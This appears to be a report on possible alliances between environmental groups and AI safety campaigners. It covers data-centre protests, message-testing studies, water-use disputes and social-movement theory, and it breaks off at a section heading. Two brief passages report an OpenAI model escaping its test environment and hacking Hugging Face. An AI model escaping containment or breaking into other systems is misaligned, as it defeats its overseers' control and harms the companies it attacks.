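None of the lawsuit's four plaintiffs is an environmental organisation. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the other three as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI and Heat Initiative, which despite its name works on children's safety online. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. It had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, as had Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance. The declaration therefore seems to have brought together people who went on to the harder task of suing jointly, which requires plaintiffs to agree on the facts, the legal argument and the remedy.

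Environmental groups could have offered useful experience from their lawsuits over genetic engineering. But California's law generally lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, so a group might have been able to support the case but not join it.

An environmental group and Public Citizen acted together in a dispute over state AI laws. In June, more than 130 organisations asked congressional leaders to reject a bill that would stop states from regulating AI. Radio Free's *130 Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) lists the Center for Biological Diversity among the signatories, alongside Public Citizen and the democracy group Common Cause, another supporter of the declaration. Groups could sign the letter without taking a view on extinction. An environmental group that values local control and a consumer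 group that wants AI laws could both object to Congress taking powers away from the states.

### Protests from the right

Humans First, a conservative group outside both movements that wants an "America First AI policy", organised the largest coordinated protest against data centres in 2026. Its chair, Amy Kremer, was an early leader of the Tea Party, the right-wing movement against taxes and government spending that began in 2009, and helped to organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. When Humans First announced a national day of protest for 18 July, it had planned 13 locations, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*. By that day there were at least 125.

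Kremer objected to both the buildings and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them". A month before the announcement, Kremer had led a letter from conservatives who wanted strict vetting of AI. But the group's website listed mostly local grievances that environmental groups would recognise, such as secrecy, water use, air pollution and noise.

*US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (Volcovici and Baertlein, 2026) reports that Kremer and some of the other organisers did not support moratoriums like the one New York had adopted. They wanted developers to be open about their plans, protect natural resources, create well-paid union jobs and face penalties for broken promises. Food & Water Watch would not accept this, because a developer could meet all those conditions and still build. On the AI systems themselves, strict vetting is closer to what moderate AI safety advocates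 want than to Sanders's ban.

Humans First welcomed anyone, and many local organisers were not conservatives. In the Californian desert, the left-leaning Ivan DelSol was helping lead a protest against a data centre that could use 260 million gallons of Colorado River water a year. Another organiser, a first-time activist in Texas, was first alarmed by unregulated AI. Volcovici and Baertlein mention no environmental NGO or AI safety group among the organisers.

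*The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*, in The New Republic, describes a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where a few dozen people shouted "We want water, not AI!" A right-wing group had called the protest, but a writer there in a jacket from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the crowd looked "mostly lefties". The article's reporter was less sure.

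## What keeps the two movements apart?

Campaigners who fought Exxon or Monsanto learned to doubt what companies say about their own products. Many public warnings about advanced AI come from the companies that build it, so environmental groups often hear them from people they already distrust. Groups that believe the warnings may still prefer to campaign about water, dislike their potential allies, or doubt that the two movements need the same laws.

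### Warnings from the manufacturer

On the day OpenAI published its policy report in April 2026, Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch called its recommendations vague and unenforceable, and said the industry was "driving completely out of control" towards crises of its own making. Jones was referring to the companies rather than their machines. Food & Water Watch called for a full halt to new AI data centres until local, state and federal authorities had written rules. By September, however, the group was using the companies' own warnings to argue for a ban on superintelligence.

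Digital rights groups have explained how to distrust AI companies and still take the danger seriously. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich, accepts that AI poses long-term risks but objects to making superintelligence the centre of the debate. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that fear of a distant catastrophe suits the companies because their profits are safe if AI stays controllable and won't matter if it doesn't, whereas rules on discrimination or pollution would cost them money now.

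They also complain that people who talk about superintelligence treat it as inevitable, and so debate how to control it instead of whether to build it. Experts' estimates of the chance of extinction are opinions about something that has never happened, unlike the odds of a coin toss. Multiplying those estimates by a vast number of future lives makes any present injustice look trivial. Loi and colleagues think the two ways of reasoning will keep conflicting until advocates give up that method.

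A chief executive loses little by giving a speech about extinction, but a ban on superintelligence would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from building the product that investors are paying for. Asking for a ban is also inconsistent with believing that the technology is inevitable. The complaint about arithmetic applies to Bostrom's sums, but advocates don't need them, because a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to about 800 million expected deaths. Critics can still object that the 10 per cent is only an opinion. Advocates' only good answer is that policymakers act on expert opinion in other fields too.

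Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group, moved closer to the AI safety position in September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) quotes the group's director, Evan Greer, who doesn't think anyone can trust "these self-interested billionaires" but believes them when they call their technology dangerous. Greer wants strict regulation, written with independent experts and the communities most affected. Greer doesn't want it to undermine open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, or to protect the largest companies from competition. Many AI safety advocates would accept all of that except the protection for open models. They object that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it, just as conservationists object that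 nobody can recall engineered mosquitoes once they are released.

Felix de Simone of PauseAI US wants AI safety groups to distrust industry too, and told Transformer that Exxon and others lied about fossil fuels. The comparison with AI companies is odd in one respect, since AI executives, unlike Exxon, announce the danger themselves.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think fear helps to sell AI, which would give executives a motive to warn of its dangers. Their *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) reports that political committees linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions on opposite sides of "AI safety" in a New York congressional primary. Schneier and Sanders regard both positions as marketing, because both companies gain from "the mystique" of a product so powerful that controlling it is the world's most important problem.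 But scientists with nothing to sell have given similar warnings. *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, October 2026) told the site's left-leaning readers about a *Lancet* study that names the malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century, though both are unlikely.

Americans on the right distrust these executives too. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservatives and liberals, who used dials to register their reactions to a script about AI risk. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei persuaded liberals fairly well but failed with conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment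 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like scaremongering in the first round now seemed plausible. Participants could worry about a real break-in without trusting anyone's forecast. But the firm had also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole change, and a few focus groups can't represent the country.

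Some environmental writers start from corporate power and reach the larger danger on their own. *AI and Ecocivilization* (2026), published on the Post Carbon Institute's site Resilience, presents the danger of AI as an extension of the disruption Big Tech already causes. Others resent the attention AI gets. In *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, Prideaux (2026) describes neighbours alarmed by a phone showing a 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI, when floods in Nepal had already faded from the headlines. Prideaux objects that people find an imagined apocalypse more captivating than the climate disaster already under way. Newspapers and donors do have to choose between the two dangers, though an advocate can answer that both deserve attention.

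### Which harms make people act?

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, has tested how willing people are to act on different fears about AI. In an analysis published a year earlier in Waging Nonviolence (2025), it argued that climate campaigners had turned scattered concerns into a global demand, while anger about AI arose over single cases, such as a wrongful arrest involving facial recognition, and stayed local.

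In March 2026 the organisation ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read arguments about AI harms, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. The 11 arguments covered harms including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. According to the organisation's own account, published by ZNetwork, environmental harm ranked first and extinction last. Anger was more strongly associated with willingness to act than fear or anxiety was.

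*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, compares arguments on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index seems to set the strongest argument at 100, so a score of 14 probably doesn't mean that 14 per cent of readers wanted to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, but a single figure for everyone doesn't show which argument produced the signatures.

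In the other large test, run in the United States in October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary scale lets them rate everything as important. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

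| | Social Change Lab | Trippenbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,467 British adults | 1,063 American adults |
| Date | March 2026 | October 2025 |
| Task | Read about AI harms, then report willingness to act | Pick the most and least compelling of four messages |
| Strongest | Environmental harm | Jobs, then children |
| Weakest | Extinction | Extinction |
| Environmental theme included | Yes | No |

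Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings of extinction do badly. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They took these ideas from research on other subjects and say they haven't tested them on AI. They also consider a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film that changed many Americans' minds about nuclear war. They answer that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people then alive remembered bombed cities. If they are right, the founders of Greenpeace had an advantage that AI safety advocates lack.

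Both research teams had a stake in the subject. The American test came from the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risk, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. This team wants rules against catastrophic AI and was looking for a better way to win them, so the poor result for extinction probably wasn't what it had hoped for. Social Change Lab had asked for $52,750 on Manifund, a site where donors fund research projects, for tests in Britain and the United States. In the year before applying, it had raised about $240,000 in total, from donors including the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund. The Climate Emergency Fund has since given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. The trial's main finding supports that choice, and Social Change Lab's article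 urges other foundations to do the same. Registering the plan in advance reduces the concern about bias but doesn't remove it.

The tests leave several questions open. People reported their willingness within minutes of reading, and messages that work in an experiment may not bring anyone onto the streets, according to the Manifund application. Averages also don't show the few people who would give up their evenings for a cause, and a movement depends heavily on them. Both tests took place before the Hugging Face incident, which made the danger seem real to the people in Engagious's focus groups. Social Change Lab also found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, Transformer reported, but an argument that frightens people may not be the one that makes them act.

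Scores in a message test don't measure which danger is greatest. An advocate who believes that AI may kill everyone can't honestly campaign about water instead just because it scores better, but they could begin with a nearer harm that they also take seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend this approach and hope that action on nearer harms will spill over to larger ones. For example, anger about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot could lead to testing before release, outside audits and legal liability, and governments could later use those rules against larger dangers. The founder's essay cites a British precedent: Molly Russell's death after seeing harmful material online helped to bring about the far broader Online Safety Act.

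The spillover would be weaker for environmental harm. Officials have to examine the model to protect children from a chatbot, but they can protect a river from a data centre by examining its cooling system, without asking what the computers are for. The environmental argument, which did best in the British trial, is therefore among those whose remedies have least to do with AI itself.

Trippenbach and colleagues found a group whom both movements could reach, which they call World Guardians and estimate at 31.2 million people across the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. These people vote, sign petitions, worry about climate change more than average and expect AI to make it worse. They also mistrust AI developers, and 60 per cent say there is too little regulation of AI. An experiment led by Tabi Ward for an honours thesis suggests how to approach them. Its 1,794 participants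 became more concerned about AI after reading about a single identifiable victim than after reading statistics, according to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*.

### Reactors, water and money

A footnote to that experiment says vivid stories "can go too far" and suggests that the mini-series Chernobyl may have done so for nuclear power. Many AI safety advocates have a similar concern. They see the anti-nuclear movement as a warning about what frightened publics do, and they cite harms such as the extra deaths from air pollution that followed Germany's reactor closures. Social Change Lab, on the other hand, proposed to study the campaigns against nuclear power and GM crops because they had mobilised people around complicated risks. These views are compatible, since a campaign can be effective even if it is mistaken.

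The dispute is sharper over water because it concerns present facts. Andy Masley, an American writer who worries about advanced AI, has become the best-known critic of claims about AI's environmental damage. Masley belongs to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Masley compares the energy used by one chatbot prompt to that of ten Google searches, a tiny amount next to the rest of a person's daily energy use. A well-known headline led readers to believe that a data centre's water use had dried up household taps, but the article was about the construction work.

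Masley thinks AI safety advocates should correct such errors even when the errors help them. Advocates already ask the public to believe something that sounds like science fiction, and people who catch them misleading others about water have no reason to believe them about extinction. Bad statistics would also attract people who don't check claims to a movement that depends on judging uncertain evidence well. People who avoid chatbots as wasteful don't see how quickly the technology is improving, so they tend to conclude that AI is useless rather than dangerous. Masley says no AI safety group is spreading the false claims.

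Environmental groups can reply that a small national share can still be a serious local burden. Fortune (2026) reports that people living near data centres experience more air pollution and noise, and that cooling the buildings takes a lot of water. In Uruguay, campaigners went to court to learn what Google was planning and discovered that its proposed centre would take two million gallons of drinking water a day during a severe shortage. Google then shrank the project and dropped water cooling. In Ireland, data centres used 23 per cent of the country's electricity last year, up from 5 per cent a decade ago. Food & Water Action's *The People Have Spoken* (2026) generalises from cases like Uruguay's when it accuses data centres of taking their neighbours' drinking water.

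A dispute in Chile shows that an objection to a data centre can be sound even when a published figure about its water use is wrong. The journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* compared the water use of Google's planned data centre in Cerrillos, part of Santiago, with that of the local population. Masley found that the comparison was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. But a Chilean court had already sent the project back in 2024, because Google had not properly considered how climate change would affect the city's overstretched aquifer.

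Better statistics wouldn't fully settle the dispute over data centres. *Data centers and low social trust*, by Masley, traces opposition to them to beliefs such as that digital goods cannot improve life, that technical progress always makes the world worse, and that a machine able to do what people do insults human dignity. Masley rejects all of these beliefs. Bill McKibben, who thinks humans don't need improvement, would probably defend a version of the last. Many Greens would say that Masley has caricatured them, since they like solar panels, but the list does describe a real difference in attitude between people who fear that AI will go wrong and people who dislike what it's for.

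Technology companies' demand for reactors makes the difference harder to ignore. After Microsoft's deal at Three Mile Island, Google ordered power from small reactors that Kairos Power plans to build. An environmental group that opposes both reactors and data centres has two reasons to fight such a deal. AI safety advocates who support nuclear power are in a more awkward position. Masley calls electricity the most important bottleneck for data centres, so new reactors would loosen one of the few physical limits on AI. Someone who favours a pause might want reactors for homes and factories but not for training models, and that distinction is hard to campaign on.

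Money causes a similar unease. Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship placed a staff member with a senator who helped lead the Senate's work on AI. To a campaigner against Big Tech, this looks like the industry paying for its own opposition. But environmental groups have taken technology money too. In 2020 the fund of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, gave $100 million each to WWF, the World Resources Institute, EDF and NRDC. Groups that refuse such donations, like Greenpeace, which takes no money from companies, can object more consistently. These donations do not show that donors chose the recipients' conclusions.

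A coalition can survive these differences if its members don't have to settle them. The pacifists and wilderness lovers who sailed towards Amchitka never agreed about reactors. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, doubts that this would work for a broad anti-AI alliance. Nguyen told Transformer that AI safety people who joined one would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who understand the situation poorly, and gave water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replied that many technical and policy people underestimate the public, and that some are "very rude and dismissive".

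### Does stopping a building slow dangerous AI?

Masley's main doubt about the data-centre campaign is whether it affects AI risk. A company that loses a planning vote usually builds somewhere else, and the United States has plenty of empty land. Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if nobody built the blocked centres elsewhere.

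The location of the dangerous work also matters. Companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen very large sites, often far from neighbours who might object, and as far as Masley knows, no local campaign has blocked one of them. Most other centres run models that already exist, so blocking those makes AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users without delaying the next generation of models. Masley also values the large sites because inspectors enforcing an AI treaty could find a handful of enormous, hot buildings more easily than computers scattered among many small ones.

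The dollar value of the projects the campaign has stalled can overstate its success. According to the founder's essay, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. At that rate, the yearly total would be a large share of the roughly $750 billion that American companies are spending on data centres this year. But the two sums aren't comparable, because a planned project's cost covers several years and many plans never go ahead anyway. Schneier and Sanders think that campaigns mostly defeat speculative, early proposals, while well-funded developers overcome resistance. In Saline, Michigan, a township of 3,000 people, local officials voted against a centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued, forced a settlement and went ahead.

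Masley would change position if local anger led to a national moratorium with strict export controls, so that Chinese companies couldn't catch up. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium bill would do roughly that. So the disagreement is partly about what the local fights will lead to. Social Change Lab's article defends local moratoria as a way to gain time to build something bigger, but its Irish example shows how that can fail. The electricity grid operator stopped connecting new centres around Dublin in 2021 because it feared blackouts, while campaigners were still trying to pass a moratorium through parliament. When the halt ended in December 2025, campaigners had no moratorium law to defend, and Friends of the Earth Ireland and two other groups are now suing over the new rules.

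Even a successful campaign might use up the public's attention. Masley imagines voters choosing between a candidate who wants strict rules for AI companies and one who wants to ban data centres, and suspects they would see the second as tougher. A politician who had backed a moratorium could then claim to have dealt with AI. Schneier and Sanders also worry about distraction, but they see the wealth and political power of AI companies as the greatest danger, and they say that campaigns should not become "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence". They want states to regulate AI, governments to tax the computing it uses, and the public to have its own AI systems. They also expect that smaller models running on people's phones may reduce the need for data centres.

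The worry depends on a moratorium and model regulation competing for attention, and so far there is little evidence either way. Food & Water Watch began with data centres and moved on to superintelligence within a year, though one organisation's staff may learn faster than voters. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi in which 10,800 British and American participants became more worried about catastrophe after reading about it, but no less worried about AI's immediate harms. That is encouraging for advocates accused of distracting people from present injustices, but it doesn't show that a voter angry about a data centre will go on to worry about AI models.

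### Keeping it out of party politics

American AI safety groups want to keep their issue from becoming a matter of party loyalty, as climate policy did. De Simone told Transformer that this must be avoided "at all costs". PauseAI US accepts anyone who agrees with its proposed solutions, whatever their reasons, and tries to speak to both parties. An alliance with environmental organisations that mostly work with Democrats and support Senator Sanders's bills could make it harder to reach Republicans. Some writers on the left are already claiming the issue for their side. Slow Boring, a politics newsletter, quotes a *New Republic* headline that calls data centres "the Enemy We've All Been Waiting for".

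Data centres are an unusual environmental issue, though, because Republicans dislike them too. In its article, Social Change Lab reports that conservatives and progressives make the same case at the same council meetings. It advises organisers to recruit churches, sports clubs and local businesses, because companies have already prepared their answers to the usual protesters. The risk of partisanship probably comes less from the residents than from the national groups and politicians who speak for them. AI safety advocates could work with a local campaign in a conservative county without endorsing Food & Water Watch's positions on energy.

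The movements also differ over breaking the law. PauseAI forbids its members any illegal activity. Extinction Rebellion uses lawbreaking as a tactic, and 20 of its activists occupied the public hall of Zeewolde's council building, with banners reading "We want Greta, not Meta", until police removed them. Rogers told Transformer that confrontational groups can help moderate ones. Insulate Britain annoyed drivers by blocking motorways, but it drew attention to home insulation, and quieter organisations then made progress on the issue. Violence, however, can discredit moderate and confrontational groups alike. After an activist's alleged threat led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices in November 2025, PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety groups should still draw on the wider anger at AI executives, because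 cautious demands about a future superintelligence can rally only a limited number of people.

Anton Leicht, a policy writer who opposes building a mass movement on AI safety, expects such a movement to adopt crude slogans and impractical proposals. Rogers thinks it needs a single aim, as climate campaigners have in limiting global warming, and suggests that groups might find one if they met regularly. Engagious tested a package of six measures, none of them a moratorium or a ban, with its focus groups: government tests of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a switch to turn AI off in a crisis, tighter controls on chip exports, freedom for states to pass their own laws, and more say for citizens over data centres. Liberals and conservatives supported the package whether or not they feared a catastrophe, and conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in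 general.

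## What does the history predict, and have events borne it out?

Participants in Engagious's focus groups agreed on six measures without agreeing about the danger. Social scientists have long studied when organisations can do the same, and why a group campaigns against one danger while ignoring another that may be worse. Someone who applied their theories to the campaigns against nuclear reactors, GM crops, nanoparticles and geoengineering could have made forecasts about AI. Events up to December 2026 allow a first check of those forecasts.

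### Why groups fear different things

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that because nobody can worry about everything, people select the dangers that suit the kind of group they belong to. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, their reasoning is that a protest group has to stay together long enough to be effective, so it takes up causes that keep its members together, and groups with different structures notice different risks.

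Kirkus Reviews describes three structures. Hierarchies are stable and resist change, and market individualists compete for gain or loss. "Sectarian" groups consist of volunteers who treat each other as equals, share a moral principle and criticise the powerful. Members can leave whenever they like, but a threat from a corrupt outside world gives them a reason to stay. Douglas and Wildavsky considered the Sierra Club fairly hierarchical. Their sectarian examples were Friends of the Earth and the Clamshell Alliance, which occupied the site of the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire in 1977.

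The classification fits the way Friends of the Earth began, when David Brower left the Sierra Club after a quarrel that was partly about a reactor. It fits later events less well, because the Sierra Club called for a halt to new reactors in 1974, so the two organisations had agreed about them for eight years by the time the book appeared. The theory also can't show whether a danger is real. Superintelligence would suit a sectarian group very well as a cause, because a few rich companies are trying to build it and the harm would be irreversible, but it might still kill everyone. In *Cultural theory and risk*, Tansey and O'Riordan (1999) applied these ideas to the dispute over GM food, among other cases, and concluded that the theory was still valuable but that researchers needed to rethink its role.

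The German sociologist Ulrich Beck put more weight on the dangers themselves. In *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident, he argued that industrial societies once fought mainly over wealth but now also fought over hazards that their own industries produce. People can't see radiation or a toxin in food, so they depend on experts they distrust, who often come from the institutions that created the hazard. Wealth gives only limited protection, so opposition can cross class lines.

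Beck's theory predicts that alarm about AI will grow as the systems become more dangerous, and that it will reach people who belong to no movement. Under Douglas and Wildavsky's theory, the same event should alarm some groups but not others. Chernobyl fits poorly with a simple version of Beck's theory, because protest surged in West Germany and didn't change in the Netherlands. But Koopmans and Duyvendak attributed that difference to national politics, not to the structure of the groups, so it gives little support to Douglas and Wildavsky either.

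### Who can work with whom

The American political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the advocacy coalition framework to explain policy disputes that last for years. An advocacy coalition can include officials, researchers and journalists as well as campaigners, so it is broader than a group of organisations that plan a march. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) define such coalitions by how their members coordinate and the "policy core" beliefs they share.

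Sabatier sorted beliefs into three layers. The deep core contains general values, such as whether nature matters apart from its use to people. The policy core applies those values to one field and includes a view of what causes the problem. Secondary beliefs concern details that people bargain over fairly easily, such as how long a moratorium should last. A textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges quotes Sabatier's description of policy core beliefs as the "glue" of a coalition and gives the example of American gun laws, where each side brings its own account of the cause to every mass shooting.

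Two groups that want to stop the same data centre can have different policy cores. Greenpeace objects to companies that take the profit and leave other people with the costs. ControlAI objects to systems that nobody could control, whoever owned them. In Sabatier's theory, these groups belong to two advocacy coalitions whose demands overlap for now. The theory is less helpful for new issues, though. Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025) note that researchers know little about how people organise around new issues, probably because beliefs about them are not yet well established. Most of the environmental groups in Low's study did not yet have well-established beliefs about AI.

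In *Social movement coalitions*, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) reviewed dozens of studies and found five factors that matter when coalitions form: social ties, organisational structure, shared ideology or identity, the political environment, and resources. They consider "bridge builders", people with ties to more than one organisation, extremely important. When day-care workers went on strike in Berlin, for example, feminist organisations never joined them. The feminists were busy with other issues, and they had nobody with links to the strikers who could make the strikers' case.

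A shared threat can persuade groups to overlook their differences, but the coalition may not outlast it. An American coalition against the Iraq war dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many members had seen the Republican leadership as the problem. A lack of resources can also end a coalition. A network of Wisconsin unions and environmentalists collapsed after ten years, partly because the unions had less staff and support to give it. Poorer partners may change their message to suit richer ones. The Ogoni people of the Niger Delta played down their main goal, autonomy, and emphasised pollution to win help from Greenpeace and the Sierra Club.

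How much a coalition's members need to agree depends on how closely they work together. In the late nineteenth century three American organisations campaigned together for clean food. Western farmers feared big business in the east, temperance campaigners thought impure food led to drinking, and a consumers' league thought women should protect the household. Their different reasons made the coalition broader. Van Dyke and Amos conclude that casual alliances can work with such different motives, but that organisations which meet constantly and plan events together need to agree on more. A literature review from the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) makes the same distinction. It also cites research in which coalition members offered better terms to people who shared their ideology.

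An old disagreement can also become more important. Feminists for Life, an American group opposed to abortion, once worked with other feminist organisations against sexual and domestic violence. After the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling in *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a central issue for feminists, the group increasingly struggled to find partners. Nuclear power could similarly divide an alliance over AI if companies' plans to run data centres on reactors became a central issue.

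### Earlier attempts to learn from these campaigns

AI safety advocates began studying environmental protest almost as soon as they began protesting. In 2023 Charlie Harrison, who had taken part in several AI protests, published two studies on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with AI safety advocates. The longer one, *Go mobilize*, drew on 70 to 80 hours of research into the European campaign against GM crops and a survey of six historians. It assesses whether protest could lead to an American pause on AI within about five years.

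In the other study, *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) spent two to four hours on each of several technologies that protesters had helped to restrain, and estimated how much difference the protests made. Harrison explained in a reply to a reader that each figure is the probability of the outcome with protest minus the probability without it.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
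|---|---|
| Cancellation of Harvard's SCoPEx balloon flight | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's halt on new GM crops | 30 to 50 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011 to 2023 | 10 to 30 |
| Cancellation of Britain's SPICE balloon trial | 10 to 30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5 to 25 |

These are one person's judgements after a few hours' reading, and the study dates the Saami Council's letter against SCoPEx a year too late. The order is plausible, since a patent dispute also helped end SPICE. The German figure depends on how far back one counts. Protests after Fukushima may have made only a modest difference, but earlier protests created the Green party that negotiated the first phase-out. Harrison also chose campaigns that had some success, so they can't show how often protest fails.

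Much of Harrison's advice has held up. Harrison told AI protesters to stop quoting probabilities of extinction and to campaign against an injustice that someone could be blamed for, as GM campaigners did with the slogan "Monsatan". Three years later, extinction came last in both large message tests. Harrison also emphasised "trigger events" that suddenly alarm the public. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. The triggers were the mad cow scandal, the first shipments of GM soybeans and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, none of which showed that GM food was harmful. Harrison's hypothetical example of a real warning from AI was a system trying to hack a data centre, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked another company.

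Harrison thought the lack of political allies was the biggest obstacle, and in 2023 could not name a politician who supported a pause. Politicians in Britain and the United States have since done so. The study was also right that consumer campaigns would be less effective than they had been against GM food, because AI companies were already deliberately losing money and could ignore a boycott.

The study was less accurate about allies. Harrison recommended working with artists, and actors and illustrators have joined AI campaigns. The study also cast doubt on whether people worried about present harms from AI could work with those who feared extinction, but Pull the Plug marched with PauseAI in February 2026. The recommendations do not mention environmental groups as possible allies, and they discuss data centres mainly to advise protesters against blowing them up.

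Some readers were uneasy about learning from these campaigns at all. One complained that *Go mobilize* never called Europe's rules on GM crops a mistake, and Harrison agreed that Europe had regulated the crops too heavily. Another, Geoffrey Miller, who more or less supports nuclear power, GM crops and geoengineering, advised studying the protesters' strategies separately from their goals.

### Five forecasts

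Someone who knew the history of environmental campaigns only up to 2022, before ChatGPT came out, could have made five testable forecasts.

1. Environmental groups will come to AI through local and material harms, as they came to nuclear power at Bodega Bay and Wyhl. This fails if they start with the dangers of AI models.
2. They will prefer halts to licensing and testing, as they did with GM crops and nanoparticles. This fails if they mainly ask for permits and audits.
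3. They will discount AI companies' warnings, as they discounted Monsanto's assurances, but will listen to whistleblowers and independent scientists. This fails if they rely on what executives say.
4. Expert bodies and grassroots groups will split, as they did over geoengineering experiments. This fails if both kinds settle on the same demands.
5. Alliances with AI safety advocates will form around a halt, which people can want for different reasons, and will come under strain over exemptions, nuclear power and donors. This fails if a halt attracts no joint action, or if the alliances last and none of the three causes trouble.

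| Forecast | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entry through local and material harms | Borne out | Food & Water Watch campaigned on electricity bills for months before it asked for a ban on superintelligence |
| Halts preferred to licensing and testing | Partly | More than 520 American groups want a data-centre moratorium, but the groups Low studied mostly ask for disclosure and new renewable power |
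| Company warnings discounted | Not | Food & Water Watch's case for a ban quotes Sam Altman and Dario Amodei |
| Expert bodies and grassroots groups split | Too early | WWF's Swedish branch promotes useful AI, but few groups in Low's study had a settled position |
| Alliances form around a halt, then strain | Partly | A demand for a pause led the London march, but no government has yet made an offer that would divide the marchers |

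The forecast about local harms was the easiest to get right, because data centres affect the people who live near them. In *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, a June 2026 article for the environmental news site Grist, Teirstein and Yoder count more than 800 groups in 49 states opposing about 1,500 planned centres. Even within one dispute, residents object for different reasons, including light pollution, greenhouse gases and fear of AI itself. Green parties fit the forecast less well. The European Greens focused first on surveillance, and Jack Lenox presented the English party's first AI policy as a matter of jobs and creative work.

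The mixed result on halts probably depends as much on governments as on movements. American groups can ask a county to refuse a building, and until recently they had little national AI law to improve. Greens in the European Parliament could vote on the AI Act, so they worked on its rules. The anti-nuclear activists Kitschelt studied had adapted to their governments in the same way. None of Low's interviewees wanted to reject AI entirely.

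A better forecast would have distinguished companies' warnings from their promises. Environmental campaigners distrust claims that help a company sell something, but they have often used a company's own words against it. Climate campaigners, for example, have for years cited research by Exxon's own scientists that predicted global warming. The forecast that campaigners would rely on whistleblowers or independent scientists was little more accurate. Food & Water Watch cited an estimate of extinction risk from Evan Hubinger, who was neither and still worked for Anthropic.

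So far there are only faint signs of a split between expert and grassroots groups. Interviewees from the World Resources Institute and the Union of Concerned Scientists told Low that they follow a "science-based" approach, assessing AI before choosing a policy. Greenpeace, 350.org and Beyond Fossil Fuels were more precautionary. But Friends of the Earth's branch for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a campaigning organisation, leaned towards experimenting with AI. Low saw differences of emphasis rather than a division.

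A split may also stay hidden because small groups often leave new subjects to others. One of Low's interviewees complained that a couple of people and one organisation could end up speaking for the whole sector. The Climate Action Network recorded its members' disagreement on geoengineering in an endnote in 2019, nine years after the campaign against the technology began. Low's interviews ended in 2025, before anyone had asked these groups to sign on to a national moratorium.

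### Ties mattered more than demands

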